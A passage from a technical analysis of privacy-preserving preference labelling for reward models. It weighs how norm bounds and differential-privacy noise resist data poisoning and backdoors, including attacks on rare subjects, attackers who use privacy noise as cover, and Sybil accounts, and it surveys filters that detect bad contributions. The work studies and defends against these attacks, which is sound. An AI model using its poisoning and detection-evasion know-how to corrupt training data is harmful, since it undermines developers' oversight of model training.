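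With 50 labels per person on the summarisation data, the method needed less than half as much noise as ordinary norm-bounded training at ε = 3 (0.46 against 1.18), but slightly more at ε = 1 (2.43 against 2.40).

AUP-RLHF would also be hard to use in a two-server system, because the server has to compare individual annotators' gradients. The aggregators can't see these gradients, and comparing hidden vectors would take far more cryptography than adding them. The theory also assumes that annotators share one underlying set of preferences. If they don't, the server may stop training or remove people with minority tastes as outliers.

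### Do real datasets have enough people?

The Reddit summarisation data used to test FedBis came from 53 annotators. In the worked setting, the noise in their average would have length 4.5, more than four times the greatest length the average could have without noise. FedBis trained on only five annotators' data at a time, which would raise the noise length to 48 in a single round.

Newer datasets have more annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. The median annotator made 67. If the mean is similar, about 3,500 people took part, and the noise would have length about 0.07, which might be acceptable for a small linear model trained in one or a few rounds.

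With the roughly 50,000 people who worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, the figure would be 0.005 for one release and 0.11 in each of 500 rounds. So if most of those people supplied preference labels, a large developer could probably train a useful small reward model with annotator-level privacy.

Vote counts need to be released only once, but the number of people judging each comparison matters more than the total number of people. Before building their dataset, the Community Alignment researchers surveyed 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each, so each prompt received about 5,000 votes. A person's 20 votes form a vector of length √20 ≈ 4.5, so the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 34 votes, which is small next to 5,000. In Community Alignment itself, even the roughly 2,582 most widely shared sets of responses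 are guaranteed only ten annotators each. Protecting someone with 67 votes would add noise of about 62 votes to each count, making the counts useless.

A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spread it over more people. Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF at ε = 3, keeping the total number of labels and training steps fixed. The noise rose from 0.14 with five labels per person to 0.46 with 50, because fewer people took part in each step.

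## How much poisoning do the norm bound and the noise stop?

The norm bound stops attacks that depend on one huge contribution, and the noise makes it hard for one or two dishonest annotators to have a reliable effect. Neither protects much against a dozen people who push the model in the same direction, especially on a subject that few honest annotators rate. In experiments, *clipping* (shrinking any contribution that exceeds the bound) has usually reduced poisoning more than noise has, at least at noise levels that leave the model usable.

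### The bound on its own

Under a norm bound of 1, k attackers who join the annotators can move the sum by at most k. They reach that maximum only if they all push in the same direction. An honest annotator who turns dishonest can move the sum by up to 2, by replacing a contribution of norm 1 with its opposite. Eight attackers who join 10,000 honest annotators can move the average by about 0.0008.

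How much that matters depends on the honest annotators' contributions. If the average of their contributions has length 0.2, as in the earlier example, 10,000 annotators produce a sum of length 2,000, and eight attackers who push directly against it shorten it by only 0.4%. The same eight have far more effect in a direction where honest annotators contribute little. If only five honest annotators rate responses about a certain small company, their contributions on that subject add up to at most 5, so eight attackers can outweigh them.

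Attackers also benefit when the bound is larger than a typical honest contribution. If the median honest contribution has length 0.3 and the bound is 1, one attacker can have about as much influence as three typical honest annotators. Lowering the bound to 0.3 would remove this advantage but also shrink half of the honest contributions.

### Eight annotators against the noise

In the setting used earlier (a norm bound of 1, 1,000 entries, ε = 1, δ = one in a million and a single release), the noise vector has length about 241, while the combined push of eight attackers has length at most 8. The noise still isn't enough to mask their push, because it is spread over 1,000 directions while the attackers concentrate on one.

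Each entry of the noise has a standard deviation of only 7.6. Bell-curve noise has the same spread in every direction, so its standard deviation along the attackers' chosen direction is also 7.6. Almost all of the noise is at right angles to their push, where it makes the model worse without counteracting the attack.

Eight coordinated annotators can therefore shift the total about as much as the noise typically does. Suppose the honest contributions cancel out along the attackers' direction, so that without an attack the noisy total is equally likely to lean either way. One attacker raises the chance that it leans the way they want from 50% to 55%, and eight raise it to 85%.

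The number stays at eight however many honest annotators take part, because the aggregators set the noise to hide one person. Eight attackers are 0.8% of 1,000 annotators but 0.08% of 10,000. Recruiting more annotators makes the noise less harmful to the model but no better at masking attackers.

A bigger crowd does help in another way, because honest contributions also vary. If 10,000 contributions of length 1 point in random directions, their sum has length about 100, but its component along the attackers' direction is only about 3. With a million annotators, that component would be about 32, four times the privacy noise.

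Spreading the same ε over 500 rounds doesn't change the number of attackers either, because the noise and the attackers' repeated pushes both add up to 500 times as much. If both aggregators add the full amount of noise, the number rises from eight to eleven. An exact calculation allows less noise, which lowers the number to four or five.

### A limit that holds for any attack

Attackers might use a cleverer strategy than pushing in one direction. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a limit on the effect of any poisoning strategy, even if the attacker knows all the training data and the training method, though not the random noise.

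Let C be a nonnegative measure of how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants. Because training is random, C varies from run to run, so let J be its average. The proof for one poisoned unit of data takes two steps.

1. Pick any threshold a. Differential privacy limits how much one unit can change the probability that C exceeds a, so Pr[C > a, clean data] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[C > a, poisoned data].
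2. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of Pr[C > a] as a runs upwards from 0. Adding up the inequality over all thresholds therefore gives J(clean) ≤ exp(ε) · J(poisoned).

With k poisoned units, the argument applies k times, so

J(poisoned) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(clean)

To cut the cost to a tenth of its clean value, the attacker needs kε to be at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. That takes at least 1 unit at ε = 8, 3 at ε = 1, and 24 at ε = 0.1.

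The same reasoning limits how much an attacker can raise the probability of an outcome they want. If a backdoor had a 0.1% chance of appearing by accident, three poisoned units at ε = 1 could raise it to about 2% at most. With seven, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer sets a limit.

### When the unit is an annotator

Ma, Zhu and Hsu's proof counts training items, but it works equally well if we count people. If a guarantee of ε = 1 covers single labels, a contractor who falsifies 100 of them is only prevented from reducing the expected cost below exp(−100) of its value on clean data, which is practically no limit. Under annotator-level privacy with the same ε, the contractor counts as one unit and can't reduce the expected cost below 37% of that value, however many labels they falsify.

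The ε has to cover the whole training run, not just one round. If the guarantee is defined for adding or removing a person, an existing annotator who turns dishonest counts as two units, for the same reason that they can move the sum by 2.

Bell-curve noise also introduces δ, which weakens the result. With δ, the theorem applies only if the cost has a maximum, and the attacker can reach a cost of zero. If the cost is 1 on clean data and can't exceed 1, then with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the limit is almost unchanged for three attackers but disappears at 15.

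The theorem shows that two annotators can't cut the cost to a tenth at ε = 1, but not that three can. The table compares the theorem with the earlier example, in which the attackers all push in one direction and the cost is the chance that the noisy total points the other way.

| Coordinated annotators | Actual chance that the total leans against them | Lowest chance consistent with the theorem |
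|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 18% |
| 3 | 35% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 15% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 4% | Nearly 0 |
| 24 | 0.1% | 0 |

In this example, at ε = 1, the attackers need 13 people to get from 50% to below 5%, compared with the theorem's minimum of three. At ε = 0.1 they need 126, compared with a minimum of 24. Part of the gap exists because the noise formula adds more noise than necessary, but even with less noise they would need seven people at ε = 1.

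Ma, Zhu and Hsu's own attacks also achieved less than their theorem allows. On a small artificial dataset of 317 items, with ε = 0.1, changing ten items barely reduced the quantity the attacker was trying to minimize, although the theorem allows a 63% reduction. They also attacked a private model that predicts wine quality, at ε = 1, and made it rate a poor wine more highly by changing 100 of 1,598 items. They suggest that the theorem may overstate what an attacker can achieve because it doesn't account for how the particular model learns, or that their attacks were too weak. A developer shouldn't rely on attacks falling short of the theorem's limit, since a better attack might reach it.

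### What clipping has stopped in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested these defences in federated learning, on images and short texts rather than preference labels. The usual attack is a backdoor. In its simplest form, *model replacement*, an attacker trains a corrupted model and scales up its update to cancel out the averaging. In a round with 30 participants of equal weight, the attacker sends 30 times the change they want, so the averaged model ends up close to the attacker's own.

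A norm bound is well suited to stopping this. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model to read digits handwritten by 3,383 people. In each round, one of the 30 participants was an attacker who tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the bound and stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A bound of 5 stopped it only with a little added noise, too little to give meaningful privacy.

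Attacks on next-word prediction had similar results. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60–70% of the time under a norm bound alone. Adding a little noise lowered the rate by about five percentage points on two of the three tasks. In a test on tweets, it lowered the rate from 43% to 35%.

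*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) studied training designed to protect each participant's whole dataset, which is closer to the proposal. The backdoor still worked when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were attackers. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the corrupted update had an unusually large norm. A bound tight enough and noise strong enough to defeat the attack also made the model much worse at its main task.

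A suitable bound also depends on the data. *FTA* (2023) set the bound in each round from the average length of the updates, after dropping the largest and smallest. This bound worked against earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on a fourth, FEMNIST, where honest updates were longer. Their length at the tenth round was 1.2, compared with 0.3 on one of the other datasets, so the bound left attackers more room. Preference data could easily have this problem, because annotators who supply many consistent labels produce long contributions.

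### Rare subjects get around the bound

The norm bound limits the size of each update, so attackers have looked for goals that need only a small one. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) targeted inputs that honest participants almost never have. Its attacks trained models to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or to read positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The attackers repeatedly brought their update back within the bound while training it, so clipping did not shrink it.

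The attacks worked when 0.5–1% of participants were malicious, and Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues report that the attacks still worked despite both clipping and noise. In the test by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked digits, which helped to repair the model.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, if a tiny change to an input can fool a model, a correspondingly small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. Neural networks are often easy to fool this way, so a norm bound loose enough to allow training on honest annotators' data may well allow a backdoor too.

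*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the vectors a language model uses to represent a few rare words. The strictest clipping that didn't harm ordinary performance slowed the attack slightly but left its final success almost unchanged. The backdoor still worked about 75% of the time with enough noise to noticeably interfere with the main task. The paper presents this attack as an exception, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021) for the finding that clipping works against most poisoning methods.

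For preference data, this fits the earlier conclusion that attackers do best on subjects honest annotators rarely rate. It also suggests that a norm bound does little to protect those subjects.

### Is it the clipping or the noise?

Training with differential privacy uses both clipping and noise, so a successful defence doesn't show which one was responsible. Jagielski and Oprea (2021) argued that differential privacy itself doesn't defeat poisoning, and that other features of private training might explain its apparent success. Razmi, Lou and Xiong followed this up in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) by varying the components separately.

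Researchers attached a small patch to half the images in one class and gave those images a false label. Without a defence, the patch fooled an image classifier 98% of the time. They then used a standard method that clips each image's gradient and adds noise at every training step. With clipping fixed, more noise reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. With noise fixed, a tighter clip made the attack less successful under some training settings and more successful under others.

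Private training at ε = 2 cut the backdoor's success to 1% or less against a weaker attack that poisoned 10% of the class. Accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. This is the most encouraging result for noise, but the privacy guarantee applies to each image, not to everything a person contributes.

The most effective defence Razmi and colleagues tested, which used no noise, was to train 200 models on separate portions of the data, have them vote on labels for new images, and keep only labels with enough votes. This also limits influence, because a poisoned image can affect only one of the 200 votes. A two-server system could do the same only by training many models on separate groups of annotators, and those groups would be small enough to make the privacy noise a serious problem.

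No one appears to have published a test of per-annotator clipping against poisoned preference labels. The closest recent work concerns labels that annotators randomise themselves, and it includes a useful result about when the attacker intervenes.

### Why it matters when the attacker intervenes

Under randomised response, an attacker can falsify a label before the device randomly flips it, or skip the flipping and send a false label directly. The second attack is more powerful because the developer corrects for random flips even on labels that skipped them.

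Count a vote for response A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. At ε = 1 each device keeps the true vote 73% of the time, so a +1 arrives as 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average. The developer undoes this by multiplying every vote by

c(ε) = (exp(ε) + 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. An attacker who changes a vote to −1 before the flipping has an average effect of −1 after the correction, like any honest vote for B. One who skips the flipping and always sends −1 has an effect of −2.16. At ε = 0.1 the multiplier is 20, so every attacker counts as 20 people.

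Suppose 60% of honest annotators prefer A, so their average vote is 0.2, and 1% of all annotators are attackers. With enough votes for the random flips to average out, attackers whose false votes still go through the flipping lower the average to about 0.19. If they skip the flipping at ε = 0.1, they lower it to just below zero, which erases A's lead. In this design, skipping the flipping does more damage when the privacy is stronger.

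Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, proved error limits with the same pattern for reward models and DPO, assuming that scores are weighted sums of features. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* extends the analysis to more general models and tightens earlier limits. If attackers control a fraction α of n labels, the error grows in proportion to the following, leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the behaviour the developer wants:

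| When attackers change the labels | Error |
|---|---|
| Before randomisation | c(ε)/√n + α |
| After randomisation | c(ε)/√n + c(ε) · α |

More labels shrink the first term but not the second. With a million labels, ε = 0.1 and α = 1%, the first term is 0.02. The second is 0.01 if attackers act before the flipping and 0.2 if they act afterwards. Lower bounds from simpler problems show that a better training method couldn't remove the extra factor of c(ε).

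The tighter limits assume that labels are corrupted at random. Zhou, Wu and Orabona let an attacker inspect the data and choose which labels to change. Their limits contain √α instead of α unless the data cover all the features well. For 1% corruption, √α is 0.1, while α is 0.01.

An experiment with GPT2-large, a small language model, also compared corrupting labels before and after the noise was added, using 1,697 comparisons of financial advice written by GPT-4o. With 10% of labels corrupted and ε = 0.5, the trained model beat its starting point 64.4% of the time when corruption came before the noise and 58.6% when it came after. With no corruption, the figure was 65.8%. At ε = 1, the figures for the two orders were 69.6% and 65.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment supports the theory, but it corrupted labels at random rather than simulating someone with a particular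 goal.

When a trusted party adds noise to the result instead, attackers can only act before the noise is added. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors from privacy and corruption then add up rather than multiply. The two-server system has this advantage as long as the aggregators are honest, because they add the noise after checking the contributions. A false contribution of length 1 therefore keeps that length, whatever the value of ε.

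## Can poisoned labels be detected without identifying who gave them?

A developer can detect a large coordinated attack in the noisy total, and the aggregators can leave out suspicious contributions without learning who made them. Neither method works well against a few annotators who lie about one subject and answer honestly about everything else. Stricter tests also tend to exclude honest answers from people with unusual tastes.

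### Valid isn't the same as true

A validity proof can only "verify that a submitted measurement is valid, not that it is true", as Geoghegan and colleagues put it. A norm check therefore catches malformed contributions but misses a contribution of ordinary length that reports a dishonest preference. In the linear reward model example, the annotator's scaled contribution was (−0.87, 0.49). Someone who wants the opposite result can send (0.87, −0.49), which has the same length.

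### The limit on any test of the published total

Suppose a developer has a test that looks at the noisy total and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its *false-alarm rate* is the chance of an alarm when a particular attacker stayed away. Its *power* is the chance of an alarm when that attacker took part. Let O be the set of totals that trigger the alarm. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for every set of results, including this one, so

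power ≤ exp(ε) × false-alarm rate + δ

This holds for any test. It also holds for tests of the trained model, provided the model learned only from the published totals and ε covers the whole training run.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this limit to explain how little an outsider can infer about one person from protected statistics, with the US census as its main application. If the outsider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the test's power is at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 4, compared with 1% for an alarm that goes off at random. The same limit applies to a developer looking for a poisoner. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that limiting every such test is equivalent to differential privacy, so a developer can't find a better test without weakening the guarantee.

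As with the earlier limit on poisoning, each further attacker multiplies the limit by exp(ε). Each also adds another δ, so for k attackers

power ≤ exp(kε) × false-alarm rate + δ × (1 + exp(ε) + … + exp((k − 1)ε))

At ε = 1 with a 1% false alarm rate, this limits the detection rate to 20% for three attackers. For five attackers, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer sets a limit.

### How many attackers would show up in practice?

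The best real test is weaker than the limit allows. In the earlier setting with 1,000 entries and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 7.6 along any direction. Suppose the developer knows which way the attackers are pushing and what the total would have been without them. The best test raises an alarm when the total leans too far that way. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the formula for its power, which in this setting is

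power = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + k/σ)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Ten attackers add 10/7.6 = 1.32, which gives −1.01, and Φ(−1.01) is about 16%.

The table also shows the effect of ordinary variation among honest annotators, assuming that their contributions have length 1 and point in random directions.

| Attackers | General limit | Noise only | Noise and 10,000 honest annotators | Noise and a million honest annotators |
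|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | Practically none | 16% | 13% | 2% |
| 30 | Practically none | 95% | 90% | 8% |

Eight attackers could raise the chance of the total leaning their way from 50% to 85%, but they would trigger the alarm only about 10% of the time, even without variation among honest annotators. Attackers who know how much noise a system adds to a sum can use it as cover. *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms* (2021) studies such attackers, and *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) does the same for bell-curve noise.

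The test's power depends heavily on the amount of noise. If each aggregator adds the full amount, the power to detect thirty attackers falls from 95% to 68%. With the smaller amount that an exact calculation allows, the test would detect ten attackers about half the time.

Random variation among 10,000 honest annotators is small compared with the noise, but among a million it is about four times as large as the noise and hides thirty attackers. Real disagreement is a bigger problem, because if each of 10,000 honest annotators leans 0.2 one way or the other on the attackers' subject, the sum varies by 20 and the test's power to detect thirty attackers drops to about 18%.

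A developer also rarely knows what the honest total would have been. Using last month's noisy total as the baseline adds that month's noise and variation to the comparison, which lowers the test's power to detect thirty attackers among 10,000 annotators from 90% to 60%. Tastes also change, and if the average honest contribution shifts by just 0.003 between the two months, the total shifts by 30, the same amount that thirty attackers would shift it.

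All these figures assume that the developer knows which direction to test. A developer who doesn't could test whether the total is unusually far from the baseline in any direction, but noise in the other 999 directions then makes the attack harder to detect. This test has a power of about 2% against thirty attackers and reaches 95% only when there are more than a hundred.

### Check questions

The limit applies only to what the aggregators publish, so they can still test each contribution before adding it to the total. They could reject a bad contribution with near certainty, while a developer who sees only the noisy total could hardly tell that they had done so.

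A simple test uses *check questions*, comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows. When annotators vote on a fixed list, each aggregator can add up its shares of the slots for the right answers to get a share of the annotator's score. The two aggregators then jointly compute whether the hidden score reaches the pass mark. The annotator's device mustn't be told which questions are checks, so it can't prepare an ordinary validity proof in advance, and the aggregators have to do more of the computation.

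With ten check questions and a pass mark of eight, careful annotators who get each question right 90% of the time pass 93% of the time, and people who click at random pass 5% of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of fifteen, the figures are 99% and 2%. Such checks would work well against bots and careless workers, but an attacker who answers honestly except when an invented animal comes up passes as often as a careful annotator.

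Gradients are harder to check because the device has already merged the labels into one vector. If the device sends the answers to the check questions separately, a dishonest annotator can answer those questions honestly and attach an unrelated gradient. To prevent this, the device would have to prove that it calculated the gradient from those same answers.

### Comparing contributions with a trusted direction

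The closest published systems use a small trusted dataset instead of check questions. They come from federated learning and were tested mostly on image classifiers. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) describes a system with one server, in which participants hold shares of one another's contributions. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The server trains briefly on its trusted data, which gives it a vector pointing in a trusted direction. Each participant trains on their own data, scales the result to the length of the server's vector, and distributes shares of it to the other participants.
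2. The participants use their shares to calculate shares of two numbers for each contribution, its squared length and its dot product with the server's vector. They share these again in a way that reveals only the final numbers.
3. The server reconstructs both numbers and checks the length. It then gives each participant a *trust score*, the cosine of the angle between their contribution and the trusted direction, with negative values replaced by zero.
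4. The participants multiply their shares of each contribution by its trust score and add them up. The server reconstructs the weighted average.

If the trusted direction in the length-and-politeness example is (−0.6, 0.8), the annotator who sent (−0.87, 0.49) gets a score of 0.91. An annotator who sends the reverse gets zero, so their contribution has no effect.

Mai and colleagues gave the server 200 clean examples and ran each round with 100 participants. When 30% of participants flipped their labels on a dataset of colour photographs, accuracy was 69% with trust scores and 59% with plain averaging. With no attackers, the trust scores lowered accuracy slightly, from 76% to 74%.

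The method exchanges far less data than an earlier system called BREA, but it is slow for large groups. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each participant exchanged about 82 megabytes per round, compared with the 1.9 gigabytes BREA needed for 300 participants. But with 400 participants, each participant's device computed for 43 minutes per round and the server for another 26. If the server computes only while the devices are idle, 500 rounds would take about 24 days.

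The server also learns everyone's trust score, and it sends the scores to the participants. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores hidden. It uses a polynomial in place of the rule that turns negative values into zero, and participants can calculate the polynomial using only additions and multiplications of shares. They then calculate shares of the weighted sum of contributions and of the sum of the scores, and multiply both by the same secret random number. The server divides the first result by the second, which cancels the random number, so it gets the weighted average without learning either sum. The server does learn each contribution's length, but honest contributions all have the same length apart from rounding.

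This privacy requires a lot of communication. In the first of the two designs, part of each participant's communication grows with the fourth power of the number of participants, so doubling the group multiplies that part by 16. The second design requires much less communication but needs a trusted outsider to hand out random numbers before training starts.

In *Strengthening Privacy in Robust Federated Learning through Secure Aggregation*, Chu, İşler and Laoutaris (2024) have each participant calculate a score for their own similarity to the current model and report it to the server, which uses it to set their weight. The design assumes that participants follow the protocol. A dishonest participant could report a better score, so Chu and colleagues suggest adding a proof that the score is correct.

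### Removing outliers

A developer without trusted data can compare contributions with each other. *Robust averaging* replaces the ordinary average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect, such as the median. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that removing suspicious contributions first and then using robust averaging works particularly well. But most systems for summing hidden vectors can only add, and it is unclear whether they can support robust averaging, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026). A median, for example, requires ranking hidden numbers, which takes many exchanges of messages.

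*FORTA* (2025) and BREA both use Krum, a rule that favours contributions close to their neighbours. According to Xia and colleagues, BREA reveals the distance between every pair of contributions to the server. The server can use these distances to group annotators with similar opinions, even if it never sees the opinions themselves.

*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) comes closest to the two-server proposal. Its servers count the binary digits that differ between each pair of hidden contributions, then add up these distances for each participant. They drop anyone whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. They calculate this on shares, so each person's result is a hidden bit, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The servers multiply each contribution by its bit before adding, which removes the rejected ones. If three annotators vote 1, 0 and 1 and their bits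 are 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1. Neither server learns who was rejected or how many were.

For 100 participants with 100,000 parameters each, the servers exchange 7 gigabytes per round. Chandran and colleagues say that the data exchanged for filtering grows with the square of the number of participants, although their reported totals only double between 50 and 100 participants. With 10,000 annotators, the servers would exchange about 700 gigabytes per round if the total grows in proportion to the number of annotators, and about 70 terabytes if it grows with the square.

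The filter did worst against label flipping, the attack most like false preferences. When 20% of participants flipped their labels, a classifier of handwritten digits reached 69% accuracy with FLiPD and 77% with plain averaging. On a dataset of human movements, FLiPD did slightly better than averaging, with 67% against 63%. FLTrust, the unencrypted method from which RFLPA takes its trust score, reached 84% on the digits and 90% on the movements, so the trusted data seems to have helped a great deal.

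| System | How it judges a contribution | What a server learns about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Similarity to a trusted direction | Length and trust score |
| Xia and colleagues | Similarity to a trusted direction | Length |
| Chu and colleagues | Similarity to the current model, self-reported | Similarity score |
| Chandran and colleagues | Distance from other contributions | Nothing |

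Comparing people with each other creates a problem for the norm bound. One person's arrival changes the mean and standard deviation, which can change whether other people's contributions count. If 2,000 annotators are at the cut-off, a single newcomer could get all of them accepted or rejected, so the total could change by 2,000 instead of 1. The noise calculation in *FLiPD* covers the distance between two accepted contributions, but not this effect. Tests with a fixed pass mark avoid the problem because each person's result depends only on their own contribution.

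### What a rejection reveals

The aggregators can exclude a contribution without knowing who made it. A temporary upload number is enough, and if the accept-or-reject bit stays hidden, they don't even need to know which upload failed. Many systems reveal the bit because this is more efficient. Revealing it does little harm for a norm check, because honest devices always pass. But an honest annotator can fail a quality check, so revealing that result discloses information about their opinions.

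Whoever chooses the test can exploit this. Suppose the server submits a "trusted" vector that is zero everywhere except at the Parkinson's feature from the earlier example. Its dot product with each participant's scaled contribution is then the Parkinson's entry of that contribution. RFLPA's four steps include no check on where the server's vector came from. Even a yes-or-no result would reveal whether each person tended to prefer the responses that discussed the disease more, and someone who takes part in 47 rounds could give away 47 such answers.

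Adding noise to the final total doesn't protect scores or bits that a server has seen. Mai and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work, partly because limiting what the similarity scores reveal could make them less useful. A system that keeps the bits hidden avoids this leak, but the developer can't tell whether the filter is rejecting attackers or, for example, everyone who writes in a particular dialect.

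The aggregators could publish a noisy count of rejections instead. If a filter normally rejects 5% of 10,000 annotators, the count varies by about 23 because of chance and the added noise. A hundred extra rejections would stand out, but thirty wouldn't.

### Attackers who lie about only one thing

A trusted dataset can only help with subjects it covers. If one comparison in a thousand concerns a certain small company, 200 randomly chosen examples have only an 18% chance of including one about it. Without such an example, the trusted direction contains no information about the company, and an attack targeting the company is at right angles to that direction.

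An attacker who pushes only at right angles to the trusted direction gets a trust score of zero. But if they point their contribution halfway between the trusted direction and their target, their score is 0.71, and after weighting they push the sum towards the target by 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5.

This push of 0.5 is half what the attacker would have without trust scores, but honest annotators lose weight too. If their contributions vary so much that their average score is 0.2, the server divides the weighted sum by 0.2 per annotator instead of 1. The attacker then moves the average by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as much as under plain averaging. In this example, trust scores make the attack stronger because the attacker can imitate the trusted direction more closely than honest people with varied opinions do.

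### Honest people who look like attackers

An honest annotator who likes both long and polite answers might send (0.8, 0.6). Their trust score against the direction (−0.6, 0.8) is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the server ignores them, even though they agree that politeness is good.

FLiPD's filter can exclude whole groups. Suppose annotators fall into two camps, and any two people from different camps are further apart than any two from the same camp. If the smaller camp makes up a share p of the annotators, its members' total distances are √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. The filter's cut-off is two standard deviations, so it rejects the whole smaller camp if p is below 20%. It would reject an honest minority of 15% but accept a 25% bloc of attackers. This may partly explain the poor results against label flipping, since 20% of the participants in those tests were attackers.

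In proving that trust-score systems work, Mai and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's data, including the trusted dataset, come from the same distribution. Mai and colleagues also ran experiments in which most participants had images from only one class, and report that their method still resisted attacks. But someone who has only cat photographs doesn't disagree with someone who has only dog photographs, whereas two annotators can honestly prefer different answers from the same pair.

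If an honest annotator and an attacker send the same vector, no calculation on that vector can show which of them sent it. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a fact it can check. The developer can justify rejecting annotators who say an invented animal exists, but how long or how warm a reply should be has no correct answer. A filter that rejects annotators over such questions enforces the taste of whoever chose the trusted examples.

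### Totals for each batch, language or vendor

A developer can also ask for separate totals for each labelling vendor, language or week. This requires a group label on each upload but no names. If one vendor's annotators suddenly prefer worse answers, the developer can drop that vendor's total and keep the rest.

Under Geoghegan and colleagues' default rules, the aggregators count each upload at most once and release each batch at most once, so the developer has to choose the groups in advance. It can't ask for totals by vendor, see something odd, and then ask for the same data by language. Each batch also has to reach the minimum size, which may rule out totals for rare languages.

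If each annotator belongs to only one group, every group's total can use the full ε, so splitting annotators into groups doesn't require more noise per total. Suppose 10,000 annotators work for 20 vendors, with 500 at each, and all thirty attackers work for the same vendor. With 20 totals to test, a 1% false-alarm rate for each would produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time, so the developer lowers the rate for each test to 0.05%. The chance of detecting the thirty attackers is still about 74%, again assuming a known direction and baseline, and the alarm now points to one vendor. If a vendor's whole staff took part, the attack would be obvious.

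Splitting the total by vendor makes detection harder if the attackers are spread out. With one or two at each vendor, no single total looks unusual. Adding the 20 totals back together also adds up their separate noise, which cuts the power to detect the thirty attackers as a group from 90% to about 7%. A developer should therefore keep one large total if it expects fake accounts scattered across its user base, and split if it worries about a corrupt vendor.

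*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) treats the participants in each training round as a group. The server receives only the combined model, collects participants' reports of how well it performs on their own data, and adjusts the reputations of those who took part in the previous round. It then favours people with high reputations when selecting the next group. An honest person can lose reputation by sharing a round with attackers, and a dishonest one can report a false result. Repeating this with different groups would gradually single out accounts that often appear in bad rounds, which moves the method from detecting poisoning towards identifying who did it.

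Group totals also don't show whether unusual labels come from an attack or from honest disagreement. A vendor in another country may produce different labels because its staff have different tastes. The developer can investigate by giving several vendors the same comparisons, or by asking trusted people to repeat a sample of the work. If the developer drops the vendor with thirty attackers, it also loses the labels from 470 honest people.

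## How can each person be counted once without being named?

The aggregators check the norm of each contribution, not who sent it. The norm bound therefore limits a person's influence only if each person sends one contribution per round. Anonymous tokens can enforce that rule without revealing who sent what, but only if someone has already checked that the annotators are all different people. Employers and labelling vendors can check this fairly well. No one has a reliable way to check it for users of a public chatbot yet, and even a perfect check wouldn't stop people from selling or lending their tokens.

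### One person, many contributions

In a *Sybil attack*, one person takes part under many identities. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts only values from 80 to 250 cm. A cheater can't enter 400 cm but can submit many false heights within the range. If 1,000 people average 170 cm, 50 fake entries of 250 cm raise the average to about 173.8 cm. Similarly, one person with eight accounts has as much influence on preference data as eight coordinated annotators, who could usually turn the total in their favor in the earlier example.

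Duplicates also weaken the privacy of honest annotators. The aggregators add enough noise to hide one contribution, so someone who works for three vendors and sends three contributions in a round could have up to three times the intended epsilon.

Fake contributions can expose a real one. Suppose the minimum batch size is 1,000, and the developer submits 999 fake votes, 600 of them for response A. If the total for A is 601, the one real annotator voted for A. A dishonest aggregator may not need fake contributions. In one mode of Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol, the lead aggregator chooses which contributions go into each batch, so it could fill a batch with one person's contributions.

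Noise can hide one real vote among 999 fakes, but it can't hide a person who sent all 1,000 contributions. In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 7.6 in any direction, while 1,000 contributions from one person could add up to a vector of length 1,000.

### Logins and proxies

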